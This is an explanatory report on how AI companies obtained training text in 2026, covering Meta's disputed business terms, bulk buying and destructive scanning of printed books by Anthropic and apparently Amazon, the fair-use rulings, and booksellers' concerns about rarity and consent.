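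The form also didn't fit the new terms well. As Cole noted, the law protects data about individuals rather than companies. A photographer's Instagram posts may qualify, but a shop's product catalogue generally won't. Neither Cole nor Koebler established that an approved objection would stop Meta from crawling a business's website.

Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw no way for business accounts to refuse except by deleting the account. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the change was meant to collect accurate information about products for sale and was "not about scraping news sites", according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). Maria Pallante of the Association of American Publishers replied that Meta was implicitly admitting it needed permission while using its market power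 to compel it. Her point about market power is the stronger one, because a company might add a permission clause merely to be safe. A publisher's agreement means little if it would lose its Facebook audience by refusing.

Norwegian publishers asked for something close to opt-in. They wanted Meta to respect their refusals, use journalism in AI products only under separate, voluntary and paid agreements, and not marginalise publishers who declined its terms. On October 28 a Norwegian court temporarily suspended Meta's terms at the request of 180 media companies.

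Meta had meanwhile retreated in stages. It removed the word "train" on October 16, postponed the terms a week later, and shelved them indefinitely on November 5, according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026). But the advertising terms still in force already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training, as Southern (2026) pointed out in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*. Some of the businesses that protested may therefore have already agreed to such crawling.

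## Printed books bought, scanned and destroyed

AI companies can copy web pages for very little money, but since chatbots became popular in late 2022 they can no longer assume that a person wrote the text. In July 2026, Maiberg's 404 Media article *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, a book database company, was offering a way around this by acquiring printed books in bulk for AI developers. "The world's best AI training data is sitting on a shelf," ISBNdb wrote on its website. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'* (Sataua, 2026) reported that orders could range from 1,000 to a million books.

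Slashdot's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (2026), a discussion page on a technology forum, reproduces more of the sales pitch. ISBNdb promised every client a non-disclosure agreement to conceal who was buying and which titles they wanted. It said clients might want one because "the optics problem is real," and a headline about an AI company destroying two million books would win no sympathy.

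### Why print from before 2022 is worth more

ISBNdb's main selling point was that books from before 2022 contain no AI-generated text. Training on AI-generated text can lead to model collapse, in which each generation of models gets worse because it learns from the previous generation's output.

Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a certain dialect word. If a model writes a thousand sentences and uses the word at that rate, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of them contains it. In that case, a second model trained only on those sentences would have no examples of the word and could not reproduce it. It would also learn the first model's mistakes.

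Model collapse is mainly a danger when AI output replaces human writing, and developers can limit the damage by keeping enough human text in their training data. Books from before 2022 are one source of such text, though they contain nothing about later events. Developers can add them without working out which passages a person wrote, which is hard to do reliably with web pages. ISBNdb also mentioned sabotage. Authors who object to scraping can now publish text designed to corrupt any model that trains on it, and older books contain no such text.

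"Old" books can be fairly recent. In the summer of 2026, an organisation called 2077AI emailed Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem, to ask for prices on 3,001 titles, including shipping to China. De Vries thought the email was spam. Sataua found that most of the titles dated from 2020 and 2021 and came from academic publishers such as Elsevier and Routledge. The email did not mention AI, but SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) notes that 2077AI presents itself as a non-profit that builds open datasets.

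### After ISBNdb's denial

On July 30, ISBNdb withdrew the offer, which it now called a market test, and denied ever buying a book. "No such service was ever brought to life," it wrote, according to 404 Media.

The denial seriously weakened the July story. Beneath its headline, 404 Media had described ISBNdb as "a company that sources printed books for AI companies", which treated an advertisement as proof of a business. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic later spoke to booksellers and found none with a record of an order from ISBNdb, according to Rhiannon Piper's *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books*. ISBNdb's page remains good evidence only that one company thought AI developers might pay for such a service.

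The surge in sales was real, however. Mike Feldman of the online marketplace Alibris told sellers on its forum that "a couple of new bulk buyers" were behind a rise in orders, TechSpot reported. He did not say who they were, but booksellers in five countries pointed to Zoom Books, a Canadian company that describes itself as a recycler. Zoom Books told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that its purchases were part of its normal recycling and trading. That may be so, but sellers described bulk buyers who did not haggle, and a reseller has little reason to pay the asking price for books that have sat unsold for 15 years.

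The firmest evidence that an AI company had bought books on this scale came from documents in the authors' copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, which The Washington Post described in January 2026. They concerned Project Panama, which Anthropic described internally as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world". Literary Hub quotes a proposal, sent to scanning firms, to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months. Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026) reports that one firm offered a "hydraulic powered cutting machine" and high-speed scanners.

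"All the books in the world" was an exaggeration. The bookseller Scott Brown points out in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* that Anthropic's lawyers defined a book as a work with an ISBN, which excludes most books published before about 1970. Anthropic bought mainly from very large second-hand dealers such as Better World Books and Thrift Books.

Anthropic also knew of a way to scan books without damaging them. Tom Turvey, whom it had hired to run the project, had helped lead Google's effort to scan tens of millions of library books that way. According to Anthropic's documents, it cut the books because of cost.

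### Following one book to Las Vegas

The Anthropic records could not show who was placing the new orders in 2026. A bookseller told Maiberg about one of these orders, for about 1,000 books, placed through Biblio, an online marketplace for independent sellers. The bookseller agreed to hide an AirTag in one of the books to help trace it. An AirTag is a small Apple tracker that signals to nearby iPhones, which pass on its location.

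GeekWire's *How an AirTag planted by a reporter led to a secret Amazon site* (2026) retraces the route. The book flew from California to Milwaukee and sat for two weeks in a distribution warehouse outside Kenosha, Wisconsin. A truck then carried it west to LAS8, an Amazon building in Las Vegas, stopping overnight in Grand Junction, Colorado.

This puzzled Maiberg at first, because LAS8 mostly prints books to order. But the signal came from the north end of the building, where Amazon has a separate operation called VGT3, whose logo is a Tyrannosaurus rex holding a book. On an online forum for Amazon workers, VGT3 workers described receiving shipments of books, cutting off the spines and scanning the loose pages. "All we do is scan books," one employee said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Secret tracking device placed in rare book ends up in Amazon processing facility*. The Next Web's *An AirTag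 in a rare book* adds that workers said VGT3 had run out of books at one point in 2026, and that some of them feared it would close.

Maiberg's story appeared on August 17. Nine days later, an anonymous VGT3 worker gave a fuller account in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. The worker unpacked the deliveries, which included library discards, German and Russian books, whole pallets of Japanese books (some still sealed), and stapled papers once presented to the British Parliament. The worker had heard that the next team scanned the barcodes to weed out duplicates. Supervisors said rejected books went back to the vendors, but the worker doubted this after seeing people throw them into cardboard boxes six or seven feet tall.

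An operator slid each book under a safety cover, took their hands away and pressed a button, and a blade sliced off the spine. The pages went to one of 20 to 25 scanners, which reminded the worker of cash-counting machines. Staff then threw the pages into another large box, where sheets from different books got so mixed up that nobody could have put a book back together.

The tag shows where one book went, but not whether anyone cut up that copy or who ordered it. VGT3 might have rejected the copy as a duplicate, and an intermediary may have run the stop in Wisconsin. The evidence for the cutting and scanning is the workers' testimony in the forum posts and the interview, which agree closely.

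The purpose of the scanning is less certain. People at the site first told the interviewed worker that the scans were for Kindles, Amazon's e-readers. The worker did not believe them, because of copyright, and said "then I saw it was for AI". Maiberg's story was already out by then, so the worker may have learned this from the news.

Amazon told 404 Media that it buys books "through commercial channels" to help "improve the products and services our customers use". It did not mention AI. Its wording would apply equally to AI training, e-books, a search tool or, given what else happens at LAS8, reprints of out-of-print books.

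These alternatives fit the facts badly. GeekWire points out that Amazon's tool for searching inside books runs on files that publishers supply. Amazon would need the publisher's permission to sell or reprint a book still in copyright, and a publisher of new Japanese books could presumably send files instead of printed copies. A buyer that wants one copy of almost everything, in any language and on any subject, is very probably collecting text for a language model. Still, 404 Media's headline about an "Amazon AI Training Facility" presented Maiberg's inference as fact. The label is also inexact, because the workers describe preparing data, and any training would happen elsewhere.

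### The case for the buyers

A company that buys its books avoids two complaints made against scrapers, since it pays for each copy and does not overload anyone's server. Many of the sellers have welcomed the money. On December 3, 2026, The New York Times reported on Jessica DuPont, who had closed her Hudson Valley shop in the spring and was struggling with her online store when orders rose from about three a day to dozens. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) quotes her as saying "all of a sudden these orders come raining in". In *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* (Edwards, 2026), another New York bookseller says the windfall saved the jobs of two assistants.

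Most of the books were also hard to sell to anyone else, and many would probably have been thrown away anyway. One bookseller Brown surveyed said that four in five of the titles the shop sold to bulk buyers had been listed online for at least 15 years, and that the shop would almost certainly have thrown them out or given them away. A South African seller had been about to discard volumes of Afrikaans poetry and many cookery books.

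The buyers' legal defence rests on Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in the authors' case against Anthropic. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had destroyed, and he noted that there was no evidence of Anthropic sharing or selling the scans. He held separately that training on the text was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that Anthropic used the text for a very different purpose from the one its authors intended.

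GeekWire goes a little too far in concluding that cutting off the spine made the process legal. Anthropic had chosen to cut its books before Alsup ruled, and the case did not involve a company that scanned its books and kept them. But the ruling gives later buyers a legal reason, on top of the savings, to do exactly as Anthropic did.

Anthropic settled the separate claims over books from pirate libraries such as LibGen for $1.5 billion. This comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, shared between authors and publishers. Authors whose books Anthropic pirated may therefore receive a payment, while those whose books it only bought second-hand get nothing.

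As of late 2026, US law on the subject is unsettled, because Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges and more than a hundred lawsuits against AI companies are under way. Brown expects the copyright questions to take years to resolve and probably to end at the Supreme Court.

A buyer in Britain would have a weaker legal position. Emily Hudson, an intellectual property specialist at Oxford, told the BBC that, as a starting point, both building the library and training on it need the copyright owner's permission there.

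### What authors and booksellers object to

Authors earn nothing from second-hand sales, whoever the buyer is, so bulk buying has not cost them royalties. They object that a company can train on a used paperback once and sell the resulting model to millions of customers, while a person who buys one may read it and pass it on. Brown complains that the companies never sought permission.

Booksellers could not make an informed choice either. Brown believes four books he sold, for a total of $439, went to AI companies. He shipped them to large warehouses in the middle of the country and does not know what happened to them. One was a first edition of *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*, a children's book from a series started by Dr. Seuss. At $150, his copy was the cheapest on the marketplace AbeBooks. In December 2026, DuPont and the colleagues she had spoken to still had only a theory about who their customers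 were.

Shops don't normally ask customers what they plan to do with a book. Buyers' secrecy about scanning matters more because many booksellers, if they knew, would sell some titles and hold back others. One seller who cancelled orders on suspicion that they were for scanning reported "a massive hit to my fulfillment rating", the score that marketplaces show to buyers.

Some decisions would still be hard even if booksellers knew who the buyer was. One bookseller hesitated over selling an uncommon book on Chicana anarchism. A future reader might then be unable to find a copy, but keeping the book would leave AI models, which are already skewed towards mainstream views, with one less source of other views.

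The most attractive argument for destructive scanning is that it could in principle preserve a scarce book. But Alsup's reasoning depended partly on Anthropic keeping its scans to itself, so the public gains no access to them. That reasoning also discourages AI companies from sharing scans with each other. If five companies each had to buy and cut up their own copy of a title with ten copies left on the market, half of those copies would be destroyed.

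### How rare the books are

Maiberg wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that the viral X post about his July story came from an "engagement farming account" and caused "a fair bit of confusion". According to SmarterArticles, the version that spread online claimed, with almost no verifiable sourcing, that AI companies were shredding the last surviving copies of eighteenth-century texts. Two days after ISBNdb's denial, TechRadar published Udinmwen's *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* (2026), with a summary claiming that a data broker "quietly ships millions of rare books to AI labs for shredding". 404 Media is a little responsible for the confusion because it used "rare books" in its own headline in August.

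Booksellers usually call a book rare when collectors want it, and the bulk buyers mostly pass over such books. Brown says they show little interest in the first editions and collectible books that now make up most of his stock. FlowingData quotes a seller who told Maiberg that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. That would exclude anything from the eighteenth century. Some confusion about the books' age may come from their subjects. *Destructive scanning and the 'fair use' doctrine* (Hyland, 2026) lists agricultural implements in eighteenth-century Africa among the topics of the bulk orders that Irish and other booksellers received, but a book on that topic could easily date from the 1990s.

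Many modern books are scarce but not collectible. Derek Walker of McNaughtan's, an Edinburgh bookshop, told the BBC that losing a copy of such a book is not necessarily a worry. If a publisher printed 100 copies of an academic text and libraries hold 75, he said, losing one more is no disaster. Walker has sold the only known surviving copy of an eighteenth-century edition, and said it would be "a much more significant problem" if someone bought a book like that to destroy it. None of the booksellers in these accounts reports that this has happened.

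xAI has publicly matched Anthropic's promise not to buy and destroy "rare or antiquarian" books, The Next Web reports. Amazon has made no such promise. The promises are also vague, since "rare or antiquarian" does not tell anyone whether a 1981 catalogue of theses on Pacific languages, one of the four books Brown sold, would qualify. VGT3's staff already scan each barcode before the book reaches the blade. If Amazon published those numbers and waited a few weeks before cutting, libraries could check their own shelves and claim the copies they lack.
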